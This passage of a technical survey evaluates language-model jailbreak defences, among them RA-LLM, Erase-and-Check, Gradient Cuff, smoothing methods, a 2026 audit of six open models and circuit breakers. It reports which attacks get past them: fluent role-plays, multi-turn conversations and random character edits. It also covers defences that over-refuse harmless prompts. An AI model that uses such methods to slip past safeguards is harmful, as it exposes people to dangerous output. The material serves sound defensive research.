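The low threshold makes RA-LLM much stricter than a majority vote, because an attacker gets an answer only if the model complies with at least 16 of the 20 copies. But the 20 per cent row applies to harmless prompts as well. If a question about household poisons sounds alarming enough that the model refuses one damaged copy in five on average, RA-LLM will reject it more than a third of the time.

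Lowering the threshold to zero would reject a prompt after a single refusal, which Cao and colleagues thought too extreme because of cases like the apples. They found that raising it to 0.35 removed the effect on harmless questions for Vicuna but let through 15.3 per cent of GCG attacks, compared with 10.7 per cent at the default.

### Results on the models of 2023

Cao and colleagues collected 150 AdvBench requests for which GCG had produced working jailbreaks, and ran two automated attacks that write in fluent language. AutoDAN evolves variants of a handwritten jailbreak, and TAP uses a second language model to refine a jailbreak. They took the handcrafted prompts from a public website where users voted for the most effective jailbreaks. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for two open models, Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B.

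| Attack | Vicuna | Vicuna with RA-LLM | Guanaco | Guanaco with RA-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98.7 | 10.7 | 96.0 | 6.7 |
| Handcrafted | 98.7 | 12.0 | 94.7 | 9.3 |
| TAP | 98.0 | 16.0 | 98.0 | 12.7 |
| AutoDAN | 90.7 | 42.0 | 98.7 | 16.7 |

On GPT-3.5, RA-LLM cut the success rate of the handcrafted prompts from 82 to 8 per cent. The results on handcrafted prompts are the most interesting because a perplexity filter stopped none of these prompts, though it did better than RA-LLM against GCG on both open models. But the 150 prompts contain only five jailbreaks, each combined with 30 questions, so a weakness shared by a few popular texts could account for much of the drop. AutoDAN still succeeded 42 per cent of the time on Vicuna, which shows that a fluent jailbreak can still work after losing nearly a third of its tokens.

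RA-LLM rejected few harmless prompts. The share of these prompts answered fell from 99.3 to 98.7 per cent on Vicuna and from 95.3 to 92.0 per cent on Guanaco, and stayed at 99.3 per cent on GPT-3.5. The 150 test questions came from Bing searches, so few probably sounded dangerous.

RA-LLM adds proportionally less time to attack prompts than to harmless ones. It stops as soon as it has counted enough refusals, and on attack prompts it added 3.93 seconds to an average answer of 20.97 seconds on Vicuna, which is the source of the reported figure of less than 20 per cent extra time. A harmless prompt draws few refusals, so RA-LLM has to check at least 16 of the 20 copies before it can rule out a rejection. Cao and colleagues measured 44 per cent extra time for the full run on Vicuna and 42 per cent on Guanaco, which is closer to what ordinary users would experience.

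The defence more than doubles the bill for a customer who pays by the token. For prompts of about 23 tokens, Cao and colleagues estimate that it adds 125 per cent at GPT-4's prices of the time and 150 per cent at GPT-3.5's. The increase is far larger for long prompts, because 20 copies with 70 per cent of the tokens add up to 14 times the length of the prompt. By the same formula, a request containing a 2,000-token document, with an answer of average length, would cost about 12 times as much as it would without the defence.

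### What refusal phrases miss

Cao and colleagues give an example in which a model, given a jailbreak with missing words, introduces itself as a large language model and offers to help with any questions. That reply neither refuses nor complies, but RA-LLM counts it as evidence that the prompt is harmless unless its opening matches the list. RA-LLM makes the opposite mistake with the question about apples, where it counts the apology as a refusal.

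The ten-token limit also makes RA-LLM miss a refusal if the model restates the question before declining. The careful partial answers that GPT-5 learned to give may contain no stock refusal phrase.

The choice of phrases can matter a great deal. *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, compared 19 judges. For GCG attacks on Vicuna-7B, a judge that matched the openings of answers reported a success rate of zero, one that searched for other text patterns reported 93 per cent, and GPT-5 reported 56 per cent. These judges were scoring attacks, not defending a model, but RA-LLM makes the same sort of decision 20 times for each prompt.

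As a remedy, Cao and colleagues suggest training the model to begin every refusal of a harmful request with a special token and to use a different opening for questions it can't understand. RA-LLM would then need to generate only one token for each copy. They left this for future work, and it would lose one of the method's advantages, that it works on an existing model without retraining.

### A theorem that covers one token

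The paper also contains a theorem about when RA-LLM must reject an attack. Take a harmful request of N tokens, and suppose an attacker inserts a block of M tokens somewhere in it. Now replace the attacker's tokens with meaningless padding and delete a share p of the whole text at random. Let β be the probability that the model refuses the result, at whichever position of the block makes this probability lowest. With enough copies, RA-LLM is certain to reject the real attack if

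$$\beta>t+c,\qquad c=1-\frac{C(N,\,K)}{C(N+M,\,K)},\qquad K=(1-p)(N+M)$$

K is the number of tokens each copy keeps. The fraction is the chance that all of them come from the original request, so c is the chance that at least one adversarial token survives. The proof assumes the worst case, in which the model complies with every copy that contains an adversarial token. Copies without adversarial tokens are identical to those of the padded text. The real attack can therefore lower the refusal probability by at most c, which leaves it above the threshold t.

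The argument is sound, but the condition is almost impossible to meet. Because β is a probability, t + c must be less than 1. At the default settings, a single adversarial token survives 70 per cent of the time, so t + c is 0.9 and the model would have to refuse more than 90 per cent of the padded copies. With two adversarial tokens, the chance that both are dropped is at most 9 per cent, so c is at least 0.91 and t + c is at least 1.11, which means no model could satisfy the condition.

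The theorem also requires N to be at least M(1−p)/p, since otherwise the deletions can't remove the whole string. GCG strings are typically about 20 tokens long, so the request would need at least 47 tokens. AdvBench's requests have between 8 and 33 tokens, with an average of 16, according to *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023). A typical attack prompt therefore has about 36 tokens, of which RA-LLM deletes about 11, so at least nine tokens of the string remain in every copy.

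Deleting more tokens doesn't make the theorem useful. With a request of 16 tokens and a string of 20, t + c falls below 1 only if each copy keeps just one of the 36 tokens. More than half of the padded copies would then be a single padding token, and the model would have to refuse many of those too. Long strings cause the same problem for general certificates based on deletion.

So the theorem explains none of the measured results against GCG. Those results depend on the strings being fragile, as SmoothLLM's do. RA-LLM removes about six of a string's 20 tokens on average, which is often enough to stop the string working. The low threshold also helps a great deal, because the refusal has to return in only a quarter of the copies.

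### Attacks aimed at the defence

Cao and colleagues tried to defeat RA-LLM in three ways, and none worked. The first was to repeat the adversarial string so that some of it would survive deletion. With the defence in place, the attack's success rate fell from 11 per cent without repetition to between 3 and 6 per cent with it. But repetition also weakened the attack on the undefended model, where the success rate fell from 100 per cent to 46 per cent with two repetitions and 31 per cent with five.

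RA-LLM releases an answer only if the model has already answered the full prompt, so an attack must work on the undefended model to get past it. Combining the two sets of rates shows that, of the attacks that did work, about 11 per cent passed RA-LLM without repetition, and 11, 18 and 10 per cent passed with two, three and five repetitions. Repetition made little difference to the defence. The test mainly shows that GCG strings, which nobody had optimised for repetition, don't work well when repeated.

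In the second test, TAP and AutoDAN attacked the defended system directly, and neither produced a single jailbreak. A rate of zero means that the search failed. In the main experiments, prompts generated by the same two attacks without regard to the defence succeeded on 16 and 42 per cent of requests to Vicuna. An attacker who knows about a defence can always ignore it, so a well-designed adaptive attack should do at least as well as a static one. Cao and colleagues also suspect that the search failed, since RA-LLM returns the same fixed sentence for every rejected prompt, which provides no information about which attempts came closer to succeeding.

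The third test modified GCG to search for a string while random tokens were missing. The loss that the search was meant to reduce stayed near its starting value. Cao and colleagues suggest that strings which survive deletion may be hard to find, and that random deletion makes progress hard to measure. Their result doesn't distinguish between these explanations. They chose not to run a fuller version of the attack because each step would take about 20 times as much computation, but Nasr and colleagues, following a standard from computer security, assume an attacker with enough computation to do this.

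Testing three adaptive attacks was more than most defence papers did in 2023, and the experiments show that RA-LLM is not trivial to break. But they give little idea of how it would fare against a capable attacker. AutoDAN's 42 per cent success rate on Vicuna, achieved without adapting to the defence, is a better lower bound on the risk than any of the three adaptive results.

### Tests by other researchers

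Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed outside test of RA-LLM, using its default settings, in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*. They used only attack prompts that had already succeeded on the undefended model. Their harmless prompts were instructions from AlpacaEval and items from QNLI, a test of judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The table shows the percentage of prompts that RA-LLM rejected, with a dash for combinations they did not test.

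| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless: AlpacaEval | Harmless: QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 99.3 | 100 | – | 23.8 | 54.9 |
| Vicuna | 98.7 | 64.8 | 30.0 | 10.0 | 33.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.0 | 86.0 | – | 4.5 | 24.0 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7 | 16.0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | – | 4.0 | 0.3 | 0 |

The results for GCG on the two open models confirm the original claim, but almost all the other results are worse. On Vicuna, RA-LLM missed 70 per cent of the PAIR prompts and rejected one ordinary instruction in ten, although it had rejected hardly any of the Bing questions in the original tests. On Llama 2 it rejected more than half of the QNLI items. Llama 2 might have refused some of those anyway, since RA-LLM also rejects a prompt if the model refuses the complete version. The other rejections probably come from the apples problem, because an item that asks how a question and a sentence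 are related makes little sense with 30 per cent of it missing.

RA-LLM rejects fewer harmless prompts and, for the most part, fewer attacks as we move from Llama 2 to GPT-4o-mini. This is to be expected, because the method has no standard of its own and relies on the model's readiness to refuse. Llama 2 refuses easily, so the check rejects nearly all the attacks but also many harmless prompts. GPT-4o-mini hardly ever triggered the check, either because it keeps complying when tokens are dropped or because it refuses in words that the phrase list doesn't contain, and we can't tell which from the rates alone.

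The low rates for GCG on the GPT models may also reflect how Candogan and colleagues chose the prompts. A GCG string found on an open model that still works on a closed one probably depends less on its exact tokens than most GCG strings do, so it should also survive token deletion better. The GPT-4 percentages are imprecise because they come from only 15 GCG and 25 AutoDAN prompts.

Candogan and colleagues presented a rival method, in which a small trained classifier uses the probabilities the model gives to the first five tokens of its answer. It runs the model once, whereas RA-LLM ran it about ten times on average. On Vicuna it caught 79 per cent of the PAIR prompts and rejected about 12 per cent of the harmless ones. It had the advantage of being trained on examples of the same attacks, while RA-LLM needs no examples.

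RA-LLM's results in other tests are mixed. Chen and colleagues name it as one of the better defences in their benchmark, but they compared defences only on Vicuna-7B, one of the models on which it had already done well. *Stop Fixating on Prompts* (2026) presents an attack on AI agents. RA-LLM made this attack less successful on agents built on Llama-3.1-70B but did not stop it.

### Erasing every possible string

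Random deletion almost never removes a long adversarial string completely. Erase-and-Check, which Kumar and colleagues proposed in the same month as RA-LLM, removes it for certain by trying every possibility. The simplest version assumes the attacker adds at most d tokens to the end of a request. The defence deletes one token from the end of the prompt, then two, and so on up to d. A safety filter, which is either a separate classifier or a language model told to act as one, checks the full prompt and each shortened version. The defence rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

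The guarantee follows almost immediately. If the attacker added 12 tokens, the version with 12 tokens deleted is the original harmful request. For a request P and any string α of at most d tokens,

$$\Pr[\text{reject } P+\alpha]\ \ge\ \Pr[\text{filter flags } P]$$

This holds whatever the string contains and however the attacker found it, even if the attacker knows every detail of the defence. The certified rate is how often the filter recognises plain harmful requests, so the operator can calculate it without running any attacks. With Llama 2 as the filter, the rate was 92 per cent on AdvBench's 520 requests. With DistilBERT, a much smaller language model that Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned for the purpose, it was 100 per cent on 120 requests. They had used the other 400 for training and validation, and since AdvBench's requests overlap in topic, the rate would probably be lower on a new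 collection.

The decisive difference from RA-LLM is that one flagged version is enough to reject a prompt. When an attacker adds 20 tokens, only one of the shortened versions is certain to be clean, and its flag could be lost in a majority vote. Kumar and colleagues show that if the defence deleted up to 20 tokens and required a majority of the versions to be flagged, it could certify protection only against added strings of at most ten tokens, and often fewer. RA-LLM's threshold of 0.2 lies between these two rules, but its random copies don't include a clean one.

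This strict rule gives the filter more chances to reject a harmless prompt by mistake. With up to 20 deletions, there are 21 versions to check. If the filter wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless texts, and its errors were independent, it would reject 19 per cent of harmless prompts. But Kumar and colleagues' filter accepted 97 per cent of harmless prompts using Llama 2 and 98 per cent using DistilBERT. This may be because errors on similar texts tend to coincide, and because they had trained DistilBERT on shortened harmless prompts. Their harmless prompts were also easy ones that ChatGPT had written, such as a request to describe the life of Marie Curie.

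The number of versions to check grows quickly if the attacker can put the tokens elsewhere. For a prompt of 36 tokens and up to 20 deletions, the defence has to check 531 versions if the attacker inserts a single block at any position. If the attacker can scatter the tokens, the defence has to try deleting every subset of up to 20 tokens, which makes about 55 billion versions. DistilBERT took 0.3 seconds per prompt to check for single blocks of up to 30 tokens, but 28 seconds for up to six scattered tokens.

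Kumar and colleagues therefore also tried checking only a random sample of the shortened versions, which gives up the guarantee. They adapted GCG to evade the DistilBERT filter, and 20-token strings got every harmful prompt past it when it checked only the full text. Checking 30 per cent of the shortened versions detected more than 90 per cent of the attacks. For a 20-token string, a sample of that size includes the clean request only about 30 per cent of the time, so in most cases the filter must have flagged the request with part of the string still attached. Without the exhaustive search, this defence, like RA-LLM, relies on adversarial strings failing when some of their tokens are removed.

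The full guarantee holds only if the attacker leaves the original request intact and adds tokens to it. Pratap and colleagues point out that a fluent jailbreak need not contain any span of text whose removal would expose a plain harmful request.

### Sampling refusals around an unaltered prompt

A model that picks its words partly at random may refuse a jailbreak on one attempt and comply on the next. *Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) uses this variation to look for attacks without deleting any of the prompt. It defines a prompt's refusal loss as the probability that the model does not refuse it, and estimates this as the share of ten sampled answers that contain no refusal phrase. If fewer than half of the answers comply, the defence rejects the prompt.

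Most successful jailbreaks pass this first step, so a second one measures how sharply the refusal loss changes close to the prompt. Gradient Cuff shifts the embeddings of all the prompt's tokens by the same small random vector, samples another ten answers and compares the result with the first. After doing this for ten random vectors u_i, it combines the differences into an estimate of the gradient, the direction and rate of steepest change:

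$$g(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{f(e+\mu u_i)-f(e)}{\mu}\,u_i$$

Here e is the prompt's embeddings, f is the estimated refusal loss and μ sets the size of the shift. The defence rejects the prompt if the length of g(x) exceeds a threshold. If the model answers a harmless question every time, with and without the shifts, all the differences are zero and so is g(x). A jailbreak tends to be close to the boundary between refusing and complying, where a small shift can change the refusal rate considerably.

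Like RA-LLM, Gradient Cuff relies on the model refusing a slightly different version of the attacker's prompt, but its threshold is easier to justify. The operator runs the defence on ordinary user questions and chooses the value that rejects, for example, 5 per cent of them. At that setting, Gradient Cuff rejected 74.3 per cent of attack prompts on Vicuna-7B and 88.3 per cent on Llama 2, averaged over six kinds of attack. It rejected 3.4 per cent of the harmless test questions on Vicuna and 2.2 per cent on Llama 2. The first step alone caught 29.6 per cent of the attacks on Vicuna, so most of the rejections there came from the shifts. Erase-and-Check rejected almost all of the same harmless questions, which came from real users of a public chatbot site, when the protected model served as its own filter.

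Gradient Cuff can require generating up to 110 answers for one prompt, and the operator needs access to the embeddings. It also depends on a list of refusal phrases. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that no list can cover every case, but they report consistent results when GPT-4 and a version of Llama Guard judged the attacks instead.

They also adapted three attacks to the defence. The adapted GCG made almost no difference on either model, and the adapted TAP made only a small one. The adapted PAIR did no better than before on Llama 2, but on Vicuna, Gradient Cuff rejected 35.6 per cent of its prompts, down from 69.4 per cent.

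## Why fluent jailbreaks survive changes to the prompt

On Vicuna, PAIR's fluent prompts got past SmoothLLM and RA-LLM far more often than GCG's strings did. Both defences alter the prompt at random, which helps only if the changes harm the attack more than the request. GCG's strings are easy to disrupt this way because they depend on exact tokens, while the request in front of them stays readable after a few changes.

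A fluent jailbreak has no such fragile part. Suppose the burglary request is written as a long story in which one person asks another for advice. If a model can still understand the request when a tenth of the characters are wrong, it can probably understand the story too. A paraphrase tells the same story in other words. The attack therefore survives any rewrite that keeps the prompt's whole meaning, and removing some of that meaning may remove something an ordinary user needed.

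This argument applies only to faithful rewrites. A summary might drop the story and keep the request, and the model would receive the plain question it was trained to refuse. That probably explains why, in Ji and colleagues' tests, summarising stopped more of the PAIR prompts than correcting spelling did.

### An audit of six models

In August 2026 Pratap and colleagues tested the argument on six open-weight models (anyone can download the weights) with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts, including role-plays and hypothetical scenarios, from more than 40 public sources such as Reddit and GitHub, and wrote some themselves. Llama Guard 3 classified the answers, and three people checked a sample of its labels. The researchers wrote down the assumption behind each defence and, before looking at the results, the pattern they expected if fluent prompts broke that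 assumption. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-Check | Self-denoised smoothing | Semantic smoothing | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 | 56 | 49 | 43 | 28 | 62.5 | 52 |
| Phi-4 | 24 | 38 | 20 | 36 | 32 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
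| Qwen 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 13.33 | 15.17 | 13.16 | 10.66 | 16.00 | 11.53 |

SmoothLLM's certificate assumes that the attack depends on a string that stops working once enough of its characters change. In a fluent prompt, the whole text is the attack, and swapping a few characters doesn't change what a role-play means. Pratap and colleagues therefore expected such attacks to succeed at least as often with SmoothLLM as without it. With ten copies of the prompt and 10 per cent of characters swapped, the mean success rate rose slightly.

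Erase-and-Check relies on deleting tokens from the end of a prompt to expose a plain harmful request. If deletion never exposes one, deleting more tokens should make no difference. The success rate was 13.16 per cent whether the defence deleted up to 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the prompt (50 per cent was 198 tokens on average).

For that test, Pratap and colleagues report 283 runs in which every shortened version counted as unsafe, yet 91 of these were successful jailbreaks. Erase-and-Check rejects a prompt if the filter flags even one version. If "unsafe" refers to the filter's verdict, it should have rejected all 91, so the test may not have followed the original rule.

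Self-denoised smoothing depends on a model filling in masked words so that the request is restored but the attack is not. With 30 per cent of the tokens masked, the visible part of a role-play still contains most of the information needed to rebuild the rest. The mean attack success rate still fell, because Granite's rate halved. Semantic smoothing depends on a rewrite preserving the request while breaking the attack. It did worst of all, with higher attack success rates on both Granite and Phi-4.

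Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any defence, so no defence could lower the attack success rate on them, and a prediction that it would stay "at or above" zero could not fail. On the other two, Granite and Phi-4, the mean success rate was 40 per cent with no defence. It rose to 43.5 per cent with SmoothLLM and 47.3 with semantic smoothing, but fell by about a fifth with self-denoised smoothing (to 32) and Erase-and-Check (to 31.5).

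Pratap and colleagues call a prompt semantic only if it is fluent and contains no short piece whose removal would disarm it, so Erase-and-Check's assumption fails for such prompts by definition. The audit adds that such prompts are easy to find in public and still work on some current models.

All the attacks were static, which strengthens the negative results but leaves it unclear whether Granite's improvement would last against attacks adapted to the defence. The audit did not measure over-refusal, so self-denoised smoothing may also have made Granite refuse more harmless requests. The audit also left out RA-LLM, whose low threshold might work better against fluent attacks than a majority vote.

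### Can typing errors weaken a refusal?

With SmoothLLM, Phi-4 gave harmful answers to 38 of the 100 prompts instead of 24. Under a standard test, a difference that large would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time. Pratap and colleagues suggest that typing errors disturb the surface wording that a model's refusals depend on, and that the effect is greatest in a model already close to complying. If they are right, SmoothLLM can increase harmful answers as well as fail to prevent them.

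The evidence is weaker than it looks because the audit makes 30 comparisons of this kind without correcting for their number. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual 5 per cent threshold by 30, so the probability would have to be below 0.17 per cent.

Erase-and-Check and the perplexity filter provide a better check because they either reject a prompt or pass it on unchanged, so neither can create a jailbreak. Yet DeepSeek's jailbreak rate rose from 0 to 11 per cent with Erase-and-Check, and Gemma's rose from 0 to 5 per cent with the filter. By the same test that gave 3 per cent for Phi-4, chance alone would produce a rise from 0 to 11 in 100 prompts less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Something other than the defence must have differed between the runs, and it could have affected Phi-4 too.

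Random sampling may be one reason fluent jailbreaks survive changes to the prompt. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 plain harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed. At the most random setting, the verdict (refusal, partial help or full help) changed at least once for 12 to 24 per cent of the requests, depending on the model. At the setting meant to remove randomness, it still changed for 5 to 12 per cent.

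These changes go in both directions and partly cancel in the overall rate, so sampling alone probably does not explain DeepSeek's rise from 0 to 11. The judge may have contributed, since Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged most of the failed jailbreaks in Hase and colleagues' small check. An unnoticed difference in set-up is also possible.

The comparison is also flawed because the undefended model answered once, while SmoothLLM took a vote over ten answers. For a prompt that Phi-4 usually answers harmfully, voting alone makes a harmful answer more likely, even without typing errors. Under SmoothLLM's voting rule, this effect could lift an average of 24 per cent to about 30 at most, which could explain a good part of the rise to 38 but not all of it. A vote over ten unaltered copies would have separated the effect of voting from that of the typing errors.

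Still, Phi-4's rate rose with all three defences that change the text and fell with the two that only block, as we would expect if changing the text weakens its refusals. But all three rises are measured against the same undefended run, so if that run's rate was low by chance, all three are too large.

In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) provide some independent evidence that random errors can weaken refusals. They made random character changes to plain harmful requests. When an attacker could try many altered versions, success rose by up to 11 to 21 percentage points on Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2. They suspect the changes split words into unusual tokens, so the request stays readable but no longer resembles the examples used in safety training. This is the mismatched generalisation Wei and colleagues described.

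An attacker with many tries needs only a few altered prompts to work, whereas SmoothLLM releases a harmful answer only if most of its altered copies produce one. Vega and colleagues also found that altering characters mostly lowered the success of attacks when models chose their words partly at random, as chatbots usually do. Phi 3, an earlier model in the same Microsoft series as Phi-4, was one exception, but only for a type of edit that SmoothLLM does not use. SmoothLLM therefore plausibly makes some models less safe, but the audit does not establish this for Phi-4. Repeating both runs a few times would probably show whether it does.

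In Pratap and colleagues' table, self-denoised smoothing lowered Granite's rate by 28 points. That is twice the size of the rise on Phi-4, which they incorrectly call the largest single-turn effect in their study. The drop on Granite would remain statistically significant after the correction for 30 comparisons, and it is far larger than the unexplained rise on DeepSeek. It also fits poorly with their explanation that the model rebuilds the attack from the words it can see. On Granite, at least, the masking seems to have removed something the model could not restore.

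### Why PAIR lost ground when public prompts did not

Earlier tests found partial protection against fluent attacks. SmoothLLM roughly halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, and semantic smoothing with its trained policy cut it by about three quarters on Vicuna. These results and the audit's can both be right because the tests used different prompts and models.

PAIR stops searching once its judge accepts an answer, so some of its prompts may have worked only once. If a prompt jailbreaks the model three times in ten, a vote over ten copies will let it through only about 5 per cent of the time, even if the typing errors have no effect. Voting alone can therefore stop an unreliable attack, but it can also make a reliable one succeed more often.

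PAIR seems to be unreliable. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, compared 13 attacks and found PAIR the second least repeatable. Repeated attempts at the same request often gave a mix of successes and failures. Each attempt used a new prompt, so this doesn't show how often any single PAIR prompt works, but it suggests that many PAIR prompts are close to the boundary between refusal and compliance.

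Jailbreaks shared online have probably been selected for reliability, because few people would pass on a prompt that usually fails. The audit's prompts were also long, averaging about 400 tokens. A role-play of that length repeats its premise in many places, so random changes are unlikely to disrupt every repetition.

The choice of rewrites may also matter for semantic smoothing. In Ji and colleagues' tests on Vicuna, choosing rewrites at random let through more than twice as many PAIR prompts as choosing them with a trained policy. If Pratap and colleagues used seven rewrites per prompt without training a policy on attacks, their version was weaker than the one with the best published results.

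Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) show in *SoK*, a comparison of guardrails, that the protected model also makes a difference. (Both surveys are titled *SoK*, a standard label short for "systematisation of knowledge".) They ran nine attacks on Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B, with SmoothLLM again swapping 10 per cent of characters. GPT-4o judged the answers, and only the highest harmfulness score counted as a success. The table gives success rates in per cent.

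| Attack | Llama 3 | Llama 3 with SmoothLLM | Vicuna | Vicuna with SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 13.0 | 2.0 | 89.0 | 14.0 |
| Handwritten prompts | 7.8 | 11.5 | 47.4 | 40.2 |
| AutoDAN | 2.0 | 3.0 | 66.0 | 52.0 |
| TAP | 13.0 | 14.0 | 53.0 | 84.0 |
| LLM-Fuzzer (varied templates) | 49.0 | 50.0 | 82.0 | 51.0 |
| DrAttack (disguised requests) | 10.0 | 15.0 | 78.0 | 41.0 |
| MultiJail (requests in Bengali) | 4.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 15.2 |
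| ActorAttack (several turns) | 22.7 | 89.3 | 23.8 | 87.7 |
| X-Teaming (several turns) | 91.0 | 85.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Mean | 23.7 | 30.3 | 62.3 | 53.7 |

SmoothLLM lowered the success of most single-prompt attacks on Vicuna, which refuses less readily than Llama 3, and cut DrAttack's success by nearly half. On Llama 3, it stopped most of the GCG attacks but had almost no effect on the others. The attacks that still work on a better-trained model may be the ones strong enough to succeed even after the prompt is changed. If so, SmoothLLM should help even less on the models of 2026, which is what the audit found.

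SmoothLLM probably did not cause two of the rises in the table. TAP went from 53 to 84 per cent on Vicuna, but it also reached 83 per cent behind a perplexity filter that let every TAP prompt through. Wang and colleagues ran TAP separately against each defended system, so its success rate in the undefended run may have been low by chance. The same caution applies to DeepSeek's 11 per cent in the audit, though on a smaller scale.

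ActorAttack's jump to nearly 90 per cent on both models is stranger. Without it, Llama 3's mean would have fallen from 23.8 to 23.0 instead of rising. ActorAttack's success rate with SmoothLLM equals the share of its attacks that got past the defence, which would mean that every answer SmoothLLM let through received the judge's highest score for harm. With no defence, fewer than a quarter of the same attacks succeeded. Wang and colleagues do not explain the jump, and an error in the scoring or in the handling of conversations seems more likely than a real effect.

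Their study also measured how often guardrails blocked harmless prompts, which the audit did not. Some of these prompts came from a collection of questions that sound dangerous but are not. SmoothLLM was among the guardrails that blocked harmless prompts comparatively often. An operator who uses it could therefore see more over-refusal and get little protection, except against optimised strings.

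In a small test from November 2026, a defence's results again varied with the model. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, had each model paraphrase the prompt before answering it. The measured attack success rate fell from 45 to 5 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 50 to 60 per cent on Mistral-7B. With 20 prompts per model, that rise is a change from 10 successes to 12. The keyword judge missed refusals written with curly apostrophes. In the main experiment, which had no defence, at least 49 of the 102 jailbreaks it counted on Llama-3.1-8B were refusals, so neither paraphrasing result is reliable.

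### Attacks spread over several turns

An attacker can also spread a harmful request over a conversation in which each message looks harmless. Pratap and colleagues ran 1,000 four-turn conversations per model and succeeded in 42.10 per cent of them. DeepSeek had refused all 100 public single-turn prompts without a defence, but the attack succeeded in 75.7 per cent of its conversations. The rate was 34.9 per cent for Qwen and 21.0 per cent for Gemma, and only OLMo, at 5.0 per cent, resisted well.

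A monitor checked each conversation after every turn. It raised an alarm in 12.1 per cent of the conversations with a successful jailbreak and 15.1 per cent of those without a successful jailbreak, so its alarms were almost useless for telling the two apart. The researchers did not run these conversations without the monitor or with any of the smoothing defences, so the 42.10 per cent figure is not evidence about smoothing.

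SmoothLLM is difficult to apply to conversations because it has to alter either the whole history or only the newest message. *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when SmoothLLM altered only the newest message, the attack still succeeded on GPT-4o 94 per cent of the time. Altering the whole history might do more, but if every message is fluent, the argument about faithful rewrites applies to the conversation as it does to a single prompt.

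Multi-turn attacks also work on undefended models. Xu and colleagues tested ten models released up to 2025, and one such attack succeeded on 25 to 80 per cent of requests, depending on the model. Other kinds of defence have worked better against these attacks. On the multi-turn benchmark *MultiBreak* (2026), the defence NBF-LLM cut the success rate from 71.0 to 19.4 per cent on GPT-4.1-mini and from 62.1 to 24.0 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B. X-Boundary, which adds a fine-tuned component to the model and leaves the prompt unchanged, cut the rate on Llama-3.1-8B to 18.1 per cent.

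## How circuit breakers reroute the representations behind harmful answers

Because fluent jailbreaks often survive changes to the prompt, an alternative is to change the model, as circuit breakers do. An attacker might send the burglary request with a GCG string attached, wrapped in a story or translated into Thai. If any of these prompts works, the model writes much the same advice. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, argue that the model must also pass through much the same internal states on the way. A developer who stops those states from leading to the advice would not need to anticipate the attack. (Zou had led the work on GCG a year earlier.)

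Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) provide some independent support in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*. They plotted the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B and found that plain harmful requests formed one group, while the same requests inside jailbreak prompts scattered into new groups. Harmful answers stayed in one group, separate from harmless ones. However, they fed in the answers without any prompt, so the plot shows only that harmful answers resemble one another. The same answer generally produces different states after different prompts, because the state at each token depends on all the text before it.

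### Layers, representations and adapters

Llama-3-8B, one of the two main models in the experiments, processes text in 32 layers. Each token starts as an embedding, a vector of 4,096 numbers, and each layer adds its output to the running total. The total at a given layer is the token's representation at that layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this total as a shared channel through which the parts of the model exchange information. After the last layer, the model converts the final total into probabilities for the next token.

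*Representation Engineering* (2023) distinguishes reading a model's representations, the vectors it computes internally, from controlling them. Reading means working out from the vectors what the model is processing, for example whether a text is harmful. Controlling means changing the vectors to change what the model does. One way to make such a change permanent, used by circuit breakers, is to fine-tune the model with a loss that measures its representations instead of the words it writes.

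The fine-tuning relies on low-rank adapters, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced as a cheap way to adapt large models. Training leaves each weight matrix W₀ frozen and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they hold only 65,536. Zou and colleagues chose adapters over adjusting the weights directly because adapters made training more stable and better preserved the model's other behaviour. The developer can add BA to W₀ after training, so the defence, unlike SmoothLLM, requires no extra computation when the model runs.

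### Two sets of training examples

The circuit breaker set contains the text whose representations training is meant to reroute. To build it, the researchers had a model without safety training write short harmful requests and answers. *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning* (2025) reports that the set has 4,994 requests on 48 topics. Because the researchers planned to test on HarmBench, they removed examples worded too similarly to its standard requests. This filter catches near copies but would let through examples on the same topic in different words.

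The retain set contains text whose representations should not change. It combines ordinary conversations from UltraChat with XSTest, a set of questions that sound dangerous but are harmless. Llama 3 already refused most direct harmful requests, so the researchers added examples of refusals to keep the training from damaging this ability. Leaving these examples out lowered the average success rate of six attacks from 2.5 to 0.6 per cent, but it also made the model less capable.

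The circuit breaker set has to produce the internal states of a model that is giving harmful help. Because of Llama 3's existing safety training, a harmful request at the start of an example can trigger the states behind a refusal instead. The researchers therefore removed the request from examples and kept only the harmful answer. Without this step, the average success rate was 5.8 per cent.

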